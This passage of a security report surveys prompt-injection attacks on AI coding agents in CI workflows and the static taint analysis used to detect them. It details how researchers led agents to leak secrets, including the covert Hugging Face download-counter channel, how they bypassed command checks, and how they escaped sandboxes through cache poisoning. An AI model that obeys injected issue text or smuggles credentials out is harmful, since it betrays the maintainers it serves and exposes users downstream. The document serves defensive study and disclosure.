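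The possible exits depended on the workflow, and in a public repository the attacker can read the workflow file to see which are available.

Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026. Anthropic fixed it on 5 May, in version 2.1.128 of Claude Code, by blocking Read from opening several sensitive system files. This change is narrower than moving Read into the sandbox, since it protects only those files.

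Microsoft had also tried to automate the search for flaws, but an AI model with access to the runner found nothing useful in an hour. The researchers then gave the model the action's code, directed its work and tested variations on what it found, which led them to the flaw.

### Novee's findings

Elad Meged of Novee Security tested agents in the vendors' own repositories, with the same default settings that customers get. In July 2026 he told Help Net Security that prompt injection was only the "delivery mechanism" in each case, and that the flaws were in how the harness decided what to trust (*An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*). *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, a set of notes on his August talk at the Black Hat security conference, gives the details.

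Anthropic patched Claude Code against three successive attacks over about three months. In the first, the action let Claude run certain Git commands without approval, because nobody is present to approve them in an automated workflow. The harness ran 23 checks on each command, many of them for characters that could insert a second command. Meged found a Git option that names a program for Git to start. A command using it contained none of the suspicious characters, so it passed the checks, and Git ran a program he chose, which exposed every secret in the workflow. Anthropic responded by removing most of the shell commands.

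Claude Code still automatically approved more than 40 commands that only read data. A second list restricted some of these to the project's folder but omitted a few that can display a file. Meged used one of the omitted commands to read files elsewhere on the runner. Anthropic replied that this was outside its threat model, but that it would be interested in a way to steal data. Meged then read the harness's environment, and a reporting feature of the action published the result on the workflow run's summary page. Anthropic closed that output channel.

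The agent could still read the secret, so Meged looked for another way to get it out. Claude's web-fetching tool could open about 98 well-known sites without asking permission. One was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish an AI model and see how often people have downloaded it. Meged set up 64 model pages, one for each possible character, and had the agent fetch the matching page for each character of the secret in turn. Each fetch leaked one character, or six bits. He then read the secret from the public download counters. The secret never appeared in a comment, commit or log. Anthropic fixed this as well and, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, eventually assigned the findings a public identifier, CVE-2026-54316.

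Google's harness separated the parent process, which held the secrets, from a child with a cleaned environment. But the two shared one list of processes, so a command run in the child could read the parent's environment, as in Guan's attack on Copilot. The workflow's list of permitted commands should have blocked such a command. However, according to Google's advisory of 24 April 2026, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), Gemini CLI ignored the detailed list in the mode that approves every tool call automatically. A workflow meant to permit only a text-printing command therefore permitted any command, which a stranger could exploit by opening an issue.

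The advisory covers a second flaw, involving pull requests. When Gemini CLI ran without a person present, it trusted whatever folder it was in and loaded settings from there. A stranger's pull request could therefore supply settings that made the runner execute code. According to Novee's report, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), the code ran before the agent's sandbox had started.

Google rated the advisory 10.0, the top of the scale. Version 0.39.1 enforces the list of commands and requires a workflow's author to declare a folder trusted if the workflow needs the folder's settings. This requirement also applies to workflows that handle strangers' text, so the update leaves part of the decision to the author. Google asked every user of the action to review their workflows and warned that some might stop working.

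OpenAI's flaw was in a workflow that looked for duplicate issues in the Codex repository. It ran Codex twice in the same folder. The first run, which had no GitHub token and supposedly no tools, read the stranger's issue and classified it. An ordinary script checked the classification, and a second run, which had a token, applied the label. But the first run could still create a file in the shared folder, and the script didn't check the folder. Meged's issue made the first run write an AGENTS.md, which the second run loaded as instructions from the project's owner. OpenAI split the work into two jobs with separate copies of the code, made the sandbox read-only and added AGENTS.md to the files that Codex protects.

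SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories.

### Why scanners and firewalls miss the exit

Secret scanners usually work by matching patterns. Many providers start their keys with a fixed prefix followed by a long random string, which a scanner can recognise without knowing the key. This works well for keys pasted into a file by mistake. But an agent under an attacker's influence can disguise a key before exposing it, by encoding it, removing the prefix or splitting it across several messages. The attacker can reverse the change because they chose it.

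Scanners could look for more patterns, including encoded versions of known prefixes. They could also search for the exact value of each secret on the runner, which would catch passwords with no recognisable format. But a model can carry out almost any transformation described to it, including ones the scanner's developers didn't think to check for. Meged's last attack left no text to scan, because the information was encoded in which pages the agent fetched.

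Pattern matching also misses many credentials that nobody has altered. In November 2026 the security company Apiiro searched public copies of a settings file in which Claude Code had saved commands that developers approved. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that 1,122 of the files contained at least one real secret. Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, flagged 564 of them, and another scanner, TruffleHog, flagged 643. Both missed the same 215 files, or 19 per cent. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* quotes Apiiro's explanation that a password in a command often looks like an ordinary word. These leaks were accidental, so the figures don't directly measure how scanners perform against attacks, but they suggest that a scanner is unreliable even when nobody is trying to evade it.

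Firewalls have trouble stopping leaks through the channels an agent needs for its work. An agent that reviews code has to post comments, and one that writes code has to upload commits. Anyone can read both in a public repository. A firewall that blocks unknown servers still has to let the agent reach GitHub, and filtering by destination cannot distinguish a commit that contains a bug fix from one that contains an encoded token.

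A published credential may be used before anyone deletes it. Help Net Security's report on leaked secrets also covers an intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026. An attacker's AI agent searched public GitHub, found a leaked credential, signed in to a company's cloud account and was extracting data five minutes after it began the search. The same searches could find a key that a misled agent posts in a comment, though the leak in this case did not involve prompt injection.

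### Using the authority without copying the credential

An attacker often doesn't need a copy of the credential, because the agent can act as a confused deputy and use it on the attacker's behalf. Levi's *GitLost* shows how this happened in an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows, a service for running agents on GitHub. The attack, disclosed in July 2026, let a stranger obtain data from an organisation's private repositories by posting an issue in a public one. According to GitGuardian, the agent fetched a private repository's README and posted the contents in a public comment. A small change in the issue's wording was enough to get past GitHub's guardrails.

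The agent's token never left GitHub in this attack. A secret scanner would have found nothing, since a README need not contain secrets. Replacing the token afterwards would not have undone the harm. The organisation's mistake was to give an agent that reads public issues permission to read private repositories.

Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reports a similar problem on Microsoft's development platform, where hidden text could lead an agent to retrieve sensitive data with a developer's permissions. The attempt to plant hidden code in a documentation project also relied on the agent's authority, because the attacker had no write access.

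A stolen credential is still more useful to an attacker than a misled agent in some ways. The attacker can use it from any machine, for everything it permits, until it expires or the owner revokes it. A misled agent can do only what its tools allow, and only until the run ends. But a GITHUB_TOKEN is temporary, so for that credential the difference may be small.

### Disclosures in late 2026

In October 2026, after Novee's talk, Noma Security, the company behind GitLost, disclosed another such flaw in the desktop version of Claude Code. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* explains that a malicious project could include a web page disguised as a test report. If a developer asked Claude to review it, the application displayed the page in a preview pane. Pages larger than 256 KB bypassed a rule against running scripts, so the page's code could read key files on the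 developer's computer and send them away. Opening the page was enough, and Claude needed no further permission to open it. Noma found a way around Anthropic's first fix, and Anthropic then released a fuller one.

On 11 November the security company Depi published an attack on the issue labeller in OpenAI's Codex repository, the workflow that the labelling example at the start is adapted from. Worty and Madder (2026), in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, used an injected issue to run code inside the agent's sandbox. The sandbox restricted the agent but shared a folder for temporary files with another program on the runner, which had left a debugging channel open there. They used that channel to escape the sandbox and read the program's memory, including the secrets in its environment. From there they reached the pipeline that publishes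 the official Codex package, which developers download millions of times a month.

Docker Sandboxes, the product in the latest case, keeps credentials away from the agent. It runs a coding agent in a small virtual machine, and a proxy outside the machine adds the API key to the agent's requests. This protects the key only if the proxy checks where each request is going. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* describes a flaw, patched on 30 November, that could make the proxy send keys to destinations the developer had not approved. To exploit it, an attacker would have needed to alter a third-party add-on for the agent, which is harder than opening an issue.

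### Who is at fault?

Researchers and vendors disagree about whether to blame the model, the harness or the customer's configuration. Aikido's Daelman traced the problem to the way most models work, according to CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you*. On this view, any agent that reads strangers' text is at risk, whichever company built it.

Meged blames the harness. He accepts that untrusted text will reach the model and sometimes influence it, so he expects the harness to prevent harm when that happens. In his account, harnesses fail because one component labels something safe and a later component relies on that label after it has stopped being true. For example, a command that only reads a file is harmless until another feature publishes its output. He wants harnesses to check safety again at the point of use. Guan similarly blames keeping secrets and powerful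 tools in the same place as outside text.

Vendors have often attributed the problem to how customers configure the agents. Anthropic's reply to Guan implies that customers should not run its security reviewer on strangers' pull requests, and its documentation warns against letting everyone start Claude Code Action. This is partly fair, since Aikido could attack Claude and Codex only after changing their default settings. But Novee succeeded with default settings in the vendors' own repositories. It seems unreasonable to expect an ordinary maintainer to configure these agents safely if Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could not.

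The repairs support Meged's view more than the others. The fixes that vendors described all changed a harness or a workflow, for example by blocking files, enforcing a list of commands or separating two jobs. No vendor reported retraining a model. The model still mattered, since Microsoft had to disguise its request to avoid a refusal, and a more resistant model would make each attack less likely to work. But a model that sometimes fails is much less dangerous if the harness gives it no way to reach the key.

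Meged also thinks that paying for each bug separately can give the false impression that a vendor has solved the underlying problem. He praises Google for describing its fix as a change to its trust model. He says each of Anthropic's patches closed the specific hole he reported, and he does not accuse the company of carelessness.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

Nearly all these thefts were demonstrations by researchers. Aikido used test credentials in a private copy of a repository, and Microsoft built its own workflow in a laboratory. Novee's tests were closer to real conditions because they targeted the vendors' live repositories. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* says that nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation of Novee's findings when they became public. Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private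 Repos via Issues*, says that nobody had confirmed any real use of GitLost either.

Microsoft observed injection attempts in public repositories, which shows that people outside research teams are trying the technique. It does not report that any of these attempts obtained a runner's credential. The clearest case of real damage came in February 2026, when an attacker published an unauthorised version of Cline's package after researchers had found the flaw in Cline's issue workflow.

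The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that they are rare. A maintainer would probably notice a key in a public comment, but might never check a log or a download counter on another site. Attackers can also delete the evidence. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) describes a November 2026 campaign that stole secrets from workflows in more than 1,800 repositories and usually removed its changes and the workflow's logs within a minute. Those attackers used stolen GitHub accounts, not prompt injection, to get the same credentials that a misled agent can expose. For now, attackers may have easier ways to get these credentials than prompt injection.

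## How does the damage spread to later scripts and jobs?

The thefts described so far took credentials from the machine on which the agent ran. A stranger who influences the model can also reach credentials that the model never had, even if the agent's own job holds nothing valuable or the model has no tools. Later steps usually act on what the model writes, and other jobs may load files that the agent's job left behind.

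### When a script acts on a model's answer

Wang and colleagues distinguish two patterns. In a Prompt-to-Agent defect, outside text reaches the prompt of an agent that has tools, and the harm comes from how the agent uses them. In a Prompt-to-Script defect, outside text influences a model's output, and a later script acts on that output. Prompt-to-Script defects were much more common in their sample, and the model involved does not have to be an agent.

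The Codex labeller has both defects, because a second job attaches whatever labels the agent returns. Removing the agent's tools would fix the Prompt-to-Agent defect, but the stranger could still influence the second job through the agent's answer.

### GitHub's summary template

GitHub keeps a public collection of template workflows for maintainers to copy. One of them, `summary.yml`, posts a short summary of each new issue as a comment. In the original version, one step sent the issue's title and body to a model, and the next step inserted the model's summary into a shell command that posted the comment. The model could only return text, since it had no shell and could not edit files or call GitHub.

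The command placed the summary between single quotation marks. Bash, the shell that runs the command, treats everything after an opening single quote as plain text until the next one, which always ends the string. As with the title check at Nx, GitHub inserted the text before the shell parsed the line, so Bash treated the model's quotation marks the same as the template's. If the summary contained a single quote, the string ended there and Bash parsed what followed as part of the command.

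An apostrophe is usually the same character as a single quotation mark, so a harmless summary containing the word "doesn't" would also have broken the command. The result would normally have been a syntax error, which a maintainer could easily mistake for a minor bug. An attacker has to write an issue that leads the model to produce a quotation mark followed by a working command. The model may not have to disobey its instructions to do this, because it has an ordinary reason to quote a command when summarizing an issue about that command failing.

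The runner executes the injected command in a step that holds a GITHUB_TOKEN with permission to write to issues. The attacker can therefore run shell commands through a model that had no shell access.

A reviewer could miss this flaw more easily than the one at Nx, because the value in this command came from the output of an earlier step. GitHub tells developers to distrust certain event fields, but this value wasn't one of them, and its name didn't show that a stranger had influenced it.

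GitHub fixed the template in late February 2026. The command now reads the summary from an environment variable in double quotes, the same fix that would have protected Nx. The old version already stored the summary in that variable but didn't use it, so the maintainers only had to change one line.

The repair did not reach projects that had already copied the template, because each copy is a separate file. Of the 519 potential defects that Wang and colleagues' scanner reported, 93 were in workflows that still had the old version. The team reported these to the repositories and recommended the patched template. Seven of the maintainers who accepted a report or fixed the flaw had a file called `summary.yml`, and the most popular of their projects had 374 GitHub stars.

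Even the repaired template lets a stranger influence what the comment says. The comment appears under the name of the project's automation, so a misleading summary could send readers to a malicious download.

### A valid answer about the wrong issue

Google's example workflow for sorting issues had a Prompt-to-Script defect that involved no injected code. The scheduled workflow, published in the run-gemini-cli repository, collected the number, title and body of each waiting issue and gave the whole list to Gemini. Gemini returned structured data that paired issue numbers with labels, and a script in another job set those labels through GitHub's interface.

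The workflow checked the labels but not whether the issue numbers came from the original list. A stranger could therefore submit an issue whose text caused Gemini to return the number of another issue or pull request, and the script would relabel it. The output would be correctly formatted, with a real issue number and permitted labels, and any shell would parse it correctly.

Some projects use a label to record a maintainer's approval, and some workflows check for such a label before they run an agent. If the model can choose which item to label, and the permitted labels include an approval label, a stranger may be able to obtain an approval that no maintainer gave.

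A format check can confirm that the model's answer is a number, or that an issue with that number exists, but not that the person whose text produced the answer has any right to affect that issue. The script has to get that information from a source the model does not control. For example, the Codex labeller takes the issue number from GitHub's record of the event, so the model can only choose the labels.

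Google could have compared the issue numbers Gemini returned with the list it had sent. This would have protected issues outside the list, but a hostile issue could still have influenced the labels of others on the list, since Gemini read them all in one prompt. Handling each issue in a separate call would prevent that. Restricting the model to a fixed set of answers also limits the harm, but only if the restriction covers the target of an action as well as its content.

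Google changed the workflow after Wang and colleagues reported it, and revised its security guidance to discuss who may start an agent. By then more than 100 other workflows had adopted the example or a close variant.

### Poisoned caches

An agent's job can also affect later jobs through files. OpenAI's duplicate-issue workflow was vulnerable to this because two runs of Codex shared a folder. Running the jobs on separate machines prevents that attack, but GitHub Actions has a cache that carries files between machines.

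Most projects depend on many outside packages, and downloading them for every run is slow. A workflow can instead save the downloaded folder in the cache under a key, and a later run that uses the same key restores the folder. Developers often compute the key from the file that lists the project's packages, so the key changes when the list changes but doesn't depend on what is in the saved folder. In cache poisoning, an attacker saves altered packages under the expected key, and a later job restores them and may run them.

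Until June 2026, any workflow running on a repository's default branch could write to the cache that the other workflows on that branch used, even if its own file never mentioned caching. An attacker who could run code in an unimportant workflow could therefore plant files in the cache for an important one.

GitHub does not let a workflow overwrite an existing cache entry, and deleting one requires a permission that many workflows lack. However, GitHub removes the least recently used entries when a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB. It did this once every 24 hours until 20 November 2025, when it began removing them immediately. An attacker could then fill the cache with junk, wait for GitHub to remove the genuine entries, and save poisoned ones under the same keys within minutes, in a single workflow run.

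The technique also works without a model. In December 2025, the security researcher Adnan Khan reported a route into the main repository of Angular, Google's web framework. According to his *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular*, the route began with an ordinary script injection in a less important repository, where running code had no direct impact. Google has since closed the route.

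### Clinejection

Later that month Khan found a similar route that started with an agent. He named it Clinejection after Cline, the coding agent whose issue workflow ran Claude with a shell. Cline's maintainers had added the workflow on 21 December 2025. It could read the repository and write to issues, and the only valuable secret it held directly was an Anthropic API key. In *Clinejection*, Khan explains how a single issue could still lead to the credentials for publishing Cline, which had about five million installs.

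The attacker starts by imitating a tool error in an issue title and telling Claude to install a helper package before continuing. The package's address appears to belong to Cline's repository. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that GitHub makes changes in a fork reachable through the parent repository's address, so an attacker can put the package there without any rights over the project. npm runs the package's installation script automatically, before Claude can inspect it.

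The attacker's code, now running in the issue workflow, fills the cache, waits for GitHub to remove the genuine entries, and plants altered packages under the keys that Cline's nightly release workflow uses. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly workflow restores the altered packages and runs the attacker's code. That workflow holds tokens for npm and for two stores that distribute editor extensions, the Visual Studio Code Marketplace and OpenVSX.

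Cline's production release workflow did not use the cache, but this gave little protection because the nightly tokens could also publish to ordinary users. The two extension stores tie a token to a publisher, and Cline published its nightly and production extensions under the same identity. On npm, both kinds of release used the same package.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He tried to reach Cline three more times, got no useful reply, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

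According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account (Rizwan, 2026), the team deleted the wrong npm token during the replacement and left the exposed one active. It then checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one. On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working npm and OpenVSX credentials. He passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every old token.

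At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Cline released a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m., and at 11:30 it marked 2.3.0 as deprecated. It also revoked the correct token.

### How much of the chain is proved?

The evidence is much stronger for the end of the chain than for the beginning.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
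| An issue title makes Claude run a stranger's code | Khan reproduced this in a copy of the repository, and Claude complied in every attempt. Neither he nor Cline identifies an issue that did it in the real repository. |
| The issue workflow poisons the cache | GitHub's rules allowed it. Nightly releases failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way typical of Khan's public cache-poisoning tool. Somebody probably did poison the cache, but Khan could not tell how they got in. |
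| The nightly workflow exposes the npm token | The anonymous email fits this, and Cline says that the token had been exposed. Neither account shows the theft itself. |
| Somebody publishes version 2.3.0 with the token | Cline and the public advisory confirm it. |

Snyk writes that the attacker exploited the flaw Khan had found. Khan says only that this "presumably" happened, and Rizwan describes the injection and the poisoned cache as things an attacker could do. Their caution fits the evidence better. An issue title is still the most likely way in, since any GitHub user could have submitted one and the later steps match what Khan predicted. The suspicious failures also began nine days before he published, so somebody else had apparently found a way in while his report went unanswered.

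### What the attacker did with the access

The harm was small compared with what the token allowed. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the public advisory, rates the severity as low. The attacker left the program unchanged from the previous version, 2.2.3, and added only an installation script that put OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on the user's machine. The security company StepSecurity estimated about 4,000 downloads during the eight hours (The Hacker News, 2026), and Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations.

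Cline says that OpenClaw poses no security risk. Snyk is more concerned, because OpenClaw can run commands and read files, so an attacker who could send it instructions would not need conventional malware. There is no sign that this attacker could send it instructions. Cline also compared its published releases with its source code and found no other unauthorised version on npm or in the extension stores.

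A more determined attacker could have published a harmful program to the same users. The exposed credentials also included the tokens for the extension stores, and Khan points out that extensions run with the user's full permissions and often update automatically. Cline replaced those tokens on 9 February.

### Repairs to the cache and to npm

Cline removed its AI issue workflows and stopped using the cache in any workflow that handles publishing credentials. Like Nx, it now publishes to npm through a direct link with its GitHub workflow, which leaves no long-lived npm token to steal. It also tests whether a revoked credential still works, instead of relying on a management page.

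On 26 June 2026, GitHub stopped workflows from writing to the default branch's cache if someone other than a collaborator can trigger the event that starts them (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). These workflows can still read from the cache. Anyone can open an issue, so the change blocks the step from Cline's issue workflow to its nightly release.

The rule depends on who can trigger the event, not on whose text the workflow reads. Workflows that run on a schedule can still write to the cache, since no outsider can start them. Google's example triage workflow ran on a schedule and read strangers' issues. If an agent in such a workflow has a shell, a stranger who misleads it may still be able to poison the cache. *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk* (Gooding, 2026) describes a setting that GitHub added in September to limit access to the cache.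 A maintainer has to know about the risk before using the setting.

GitHub, which owns npm, announced that npm version 12 would stop running installation scripts by default. The attack Khan demonstrated on Cline began with such a script, and Cline version 2.3.0 used another to install OpenClaw. Users can still approve individual scripts, so a stranger might persuade an agent with a shell to approve one. Maintainers can also choose staged publishing, which holds each new version until a person approves it with two-factor authentication, so a stolen token alone would not be enough to release one.

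### Which credentials should a maintainer count?

Someone who checked only Cline's issue workflow would have found an API key and a token with few permissions, but missed the publishing tokens that a stranger could reach through the cache.

A maintainer therefore has to count the credentials of every job that uses something the agent's job can change, including the agent's answer, labels, comments, shared files and cache entries. If one of those jobs can change something that another job uses, the other job's credentials count too. The Codex labeller is another example, since Worty and Madder also used cache poisoning to get from it to the pipeline that publishes Codex.

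The permissions of each credential matter more than its name or intended use, as with Cline's nightly tokens. Moving a token into a separate job keeps it off the agent's machine, so the agent can't read it directly. But this doesn't help if the separate job then runs code that the agent's job supplied, or applies the agent's answer to whatever target the answer specifies.

These connections can be hard to find when starting from the agent. At Cline, the connection was visible only in the nightly workflow, which restored packages from the cache. A maintainer may find it easier to start with the jobs that hold the most powerful credentials and trace everything they load or run back to its source.

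## How does static analysis trace outside text through a workflow?

A person tracing everything a job loads or runs back to its source can easily miss a step. Static analysis automates this tracing by examining a program without running it. For a workflow, the program consists of the workflow file, the scripts inside it and the definitions of the actions it calls. The form of static analysis that suits injection best is taint analysis, which marks untrusted data at its sources and checks whether it can reach a dangerous place, called a sink. If the data first passes through a sanitizer, a step that makes it safe for that sink, the analysis drops the path.

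### An issue title in a shell script

zizmor is a linter for GitHub Actions, meaning a tool that checks files against a set of rules. zizmor's *Audit Rules* illustrates script injection with a workflow that checks whether an issue's title follows a set format. An expression inserts the title into a shell script. The title is the source, and the script is the sink.

The environment variable that would have protected Nx acts as the sanitizer here, because it passes the title to the script only as a value. zizmor warns against referring to the variable through another GitHub expression, because that would reintroduce the original defect.

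### Pattern rules and data-flow analysis

A pattern rule can find this defect by looking at one place in the file. zizmor's rule searches scripts for expressions and reports those that an attacker can control, such as the issue title. In its stricter modes, it reports every expression in a script, including ones that are probably safe, because its developers think permitting some is more error-prone than forbidding them all.

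A rule that looks for known event fields can miss outside text that arrives under another name. In an example from GitHub, a workflow downloads an artifact, which is a bundle of files saved by another workflow. It stores the contents of one file as a step's output, then inserts that output into a script. The dangerous line contains only an output name that the maintainers chose, so the rule finds nothing to match.

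GitHub's CodeQL originally had a single query for workflows, with the same limitation. GitHub later added data-flow analysis, which follows values between steps, jobs and whole workflows. In the artifact example, CodeQL first has to determine whether the artifact is untrusted. The workflow starts whenever another workflow finishes, on any branch, and takes its files from that run. A stranger's pull request could have started that run, so the artifact is untrusted. CodeQL then has to detect that a shell script reads one of the files and writes its contents to an output. It handles assignments, pipelines and redirections in Bash without fully parsing the language.

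The analysis also needs information about how third-party actions handle data. GitHub examined thousands of popular actions and recorded 62 sources, 2,199 sinks and 129 summaries. A summary records that an action passes data from one of its inputs to an output or an environment variable, so the analysis can keep tracing the data from there without reading the action's code.

Platform restrictions can rule out some paths. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) stopped CodeQL from treating the label of a pull request's source branch as capable of injection, because the label cannot contain the line break that an attack like the one on Azure CLI needs to set extra variables. The same release limited the cache-poisoning queries to triggers that GitHub still allows to write to the shared cache.

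### What an analysis of agents needs to know

An ordinary taint analysis treats an agent like any other action, so it has no basis for reporting outside text that reaches the prompt unless someone specifies which input is the prompt. A pattern rule can supply part of this information. According to sisaku-security's *AI Action Prompt Injection Rule*, its linter recognises known AI actions by the start of their names and searches only four of their inputs for expressions that contain untrusted fields. Trail of Bits' *Agentic Actions Auditor*, a guide for checking such workflows, says that reviewers most often miss outside text that enters the prompt through an environment variable, because the prompt then contains no expression.

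In July 2026, GitHub began to cover prompts too, adding a CodeQL query that detects untrusted values flowing into a model's system prompt in JavaScript and TypeScript programs. For GitHub Actions workflows, GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* (2026) lists only corrections to two existing queries.

Wang and colleagues built TaintAWI, a static analyser for agents in workflows. It uses a catalogue of AI actions, a graph of each workflow, and an assumption about what happens inside a model.

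To build the catalogue, they gave a language model the metadata, documentation and source files of 1,033 actions. The model recorded whether each action ran an agent, which inputs became prompts, which outputs a model wrote, and which settings restricted callers. The researchers checked 100 of the records by hand and agreed with 95.9 per cent of the fields. They also reviewed the most widely used actions in full. These are three of the entries:

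| Action | Type | Prompt inputs | Outputs written by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code action | Agent | `prompt` | `execution_file`, `structured_output` |
| OpenAI's Codex action | Agent | `prompt`, `prompt-file` | `final-message`, `output-file` |
| GitHub's AI inference action | Model without tools | `prompt`, `prompt-file`, `system-prompt`, `system-prompt-file` | `response`, `response-file` |

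An action that runs an agent is relevant if it has a prompt input. An action that calls a model without tools must also have a recorded output that a later step could use. By this test, 292 of the actions were relevant, and 113 of those ran agents.

If the catalogue omits an output, the analysis misses every path through that output. For ordinary code, software can check catalogue entries written by a language model. *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (2026) has an agent describe how data flows through methods in large Go programs, then tries to prove that the description omits no flow. It succeeded for 93 per cent of the methods. A similar check might work for an action's own code, but not for the model that the action calls, since no code describes how a model uses its prompt.

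TaintAWI's graph records where each value in a workflow can go. For a workflow *W*, it has the form *G<sub>W</sub>* = (*V*, *E<sub>cf</sub>*, *E<sub>df</sub>*, *α*). The nodes *V* are values and places where something runs. Control-flow edges *E<sub>cf</sub>* show where execution may pass from one node to another, and data-flow edges *E<sub>df</sub>* show where one value may enter another. The attributes *α* hold details such as which job a node belongs to. The edges connect steps, jobs and reusable workflows, which other workflows can call like functions. TaintAWI also follows common operations inside shell scripts, such as assigning a variable or writing a file.

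### The five rules

Wang and colleagues write τ(*u*) = ⊤ when the value *u* is tainted, and *u* ⇝ *v* when the graph has a data-flow path from *u* to *v*. *A* is one use of an AI action, and Prompt(*A*) and Output(*A*) are its catalogued inputs and outputs. *Src* contains the values that a stranger can influence, and *Snk*<sub>P2S</sub> contains the later operations that can change something, such as editing an issue or uploading code.

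| Rule | In words | In notation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A value that a stranger can influence is tainted. | *u* ∈ *Src* → τ(*u*) = ⊤ |
| 2 | Whatever a tainted value flows into is tainted. | τ(*u*) = ⊤, *u* ⇝ *v* → τ(*v*) = ⊤ |
| 3 | A tainted prompt input of an agent is a Prompt-to-Agent defect. | τ(*u*) = ⊤, *u* ∈ Prompt(*A*), *A* ∈ Agentic → P2A |
| 4 | If the prompt is tainted, so is everything the model writes in reply. | τ(*u*) = ⊤, *u* ∈ Prompt(*A*), *v* ∈ Output(*A*) → τ(*v*) = ⊤ |
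| 5 | A tainted model output that flows into a sensitive operation is a Prompt-to-Script defect. | τ(*v*) = ⊤, *v* ∈ Output(*A*), *v* ⇝ *w*, *w* ∈ *Snk*<sub>P2S</sub> → P2S |

Any taint analysis would include rules 1 and 2. Rule 4 carries taint from the model's prompt to its answer. In ordinary code, an analyser can trace how a program copies or transforms a value, but a workflow file does not show how a model's answer depends on its prompt. TaintAWI therefore assumes that the answer always depends on the prompt.

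### The rules applied to the Codex labeller

Wang and colleagues give a simplified version of the Codex issue labeller. One job asks Codex to choose labels for a new issue, and another job attaches them. The rules apply to it in this order:

1. Anyone can write an issue's title and body, so Rule 1 marks both as tainted. It does not mark the issue's number, which GitHub assigns.
2. Two expressions insert the title and body into the Codex action's `prompt` input. Rule 2 marks that input.
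3. The catalogue lists the action as an agent and `prompt` as one of its prompt inputs. Rule 3 therefore reports a Prompt-to-Agent defect.
4. The catalogue also lists `final-message` as an output that the model writes. Rule 4 marks it.
5. The workflow makes `final-message` the output of the first job, and the second job copies it into an environment variable. A script then extracts the labels into a shell variable. Rule 2 marks each of these in turn.
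6. The script passes each label to a command that edits the issue. That command is a listed sink, so Rule 5 reports a Prompt-to-Script defect.

A pattern rule could have found the Prompt-to-Agent defect, because the expressions appear in the prompt itself. It would probably have missed the other defect, because the command refers only to a shell variable.

The rules show that a path exists, but not how much damage an attacker could do through it. OpenAI's *Issue Labeler* workflow, as of April 2026, limited that damage. The job that ran Codex could read the repository's contents but had no write permission. The job that attached the labels passed each one as a separate quoted argument, so a label could not become shell code as the summary did in GitHub's template. The prompt listed 24 labels for Codex to choose from, but the script did not enforce the list, so a stranger who misled Codex could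 have attached one of the repository's other labels.

The rules would report neither defect if the prompt contained only the issue's number and Codex fetched the text itself. The number is not tainted, and the fetch happens at run time, outside the graph. Codex would still read the stranger's text, as Claude did in RyotaK's attack, so a clean result would show only that no tainted event field reaches the prompt through the workflow. Trail of Bits tells auditors to search prompts for commands that fetch issues or pull requests, and to note that static analysis cannot detect the fetch. Fendley and colleagues instead track taint while the workflow runs.

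### Guards

A path in the graph is not exploitable if no stranger can start the workflow that contains it. After applying the rules, TaintAWI checks the trigger, the conditions on each job and step, and the action's own settings, then discards paths that a stranger cannot reach. Wang and colleagues classify these guards as sanitizers, although they leave the text unchanged and only prevent the agent or script from running.

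TaintAWI has to check a guard's value as well as its presence. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* explains that by default only people with write access to a repository can run the action. The labeller overrides this default with a wildcard that admits everyone, so the setting removes no paths.

The full labeller also restricts its first job, which runs only in OpenAI's own repository and only when someone has opened an issue or added a particular label. The repository check stops copies of the project from running the job, but it doesn't stop strangers from triggering it in the original. Adding a label requires permission, but a stranger can open an issue, so an analyser that accounted for only the label check would wrongly mark the workflow as safe.

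zizmor has rules for several easily overlooked flaws in guards. One flags workflows that admit a trusted bot by checking who acted last on a pull request, because an attacker can arrange for the bot to act last on a pull request that contains the attacker's code. Another flags conditions that search for a branch name inside a longer string, since a branch called "mai" would pass a check meant for "main". A third flags conditions that are always true because of a stray line break.

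Even a sound check on the caller does not prevent indirect triggering, as in the attacks on Copilot. GitHub warns that checking who commented is unreliable because somebody else may have changed the code under review. TaintAWI treats an effective maintainer-only condition as blocking the path. That fits its threat model, in which the stranger triggers the workflow, but it leaves indirectly triggered attacks out of the results.

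### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a sanitizer

Many of the vulnerable workflows told the agent to ignore injected instructions. TaintAWI disregards this defence. A sanitizer justifies dropping a path only if it works for every text a stranger might write. Quoting a shell variable meets that standard, but an instruction in the prompt at best makes some attacks less likely to succeed. An analyser could reasonably mention the instruction when ranking findings, but dropping the path would hide defects in the workflows whose authors rely on the instruction most.

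### The cost of tainting every answer

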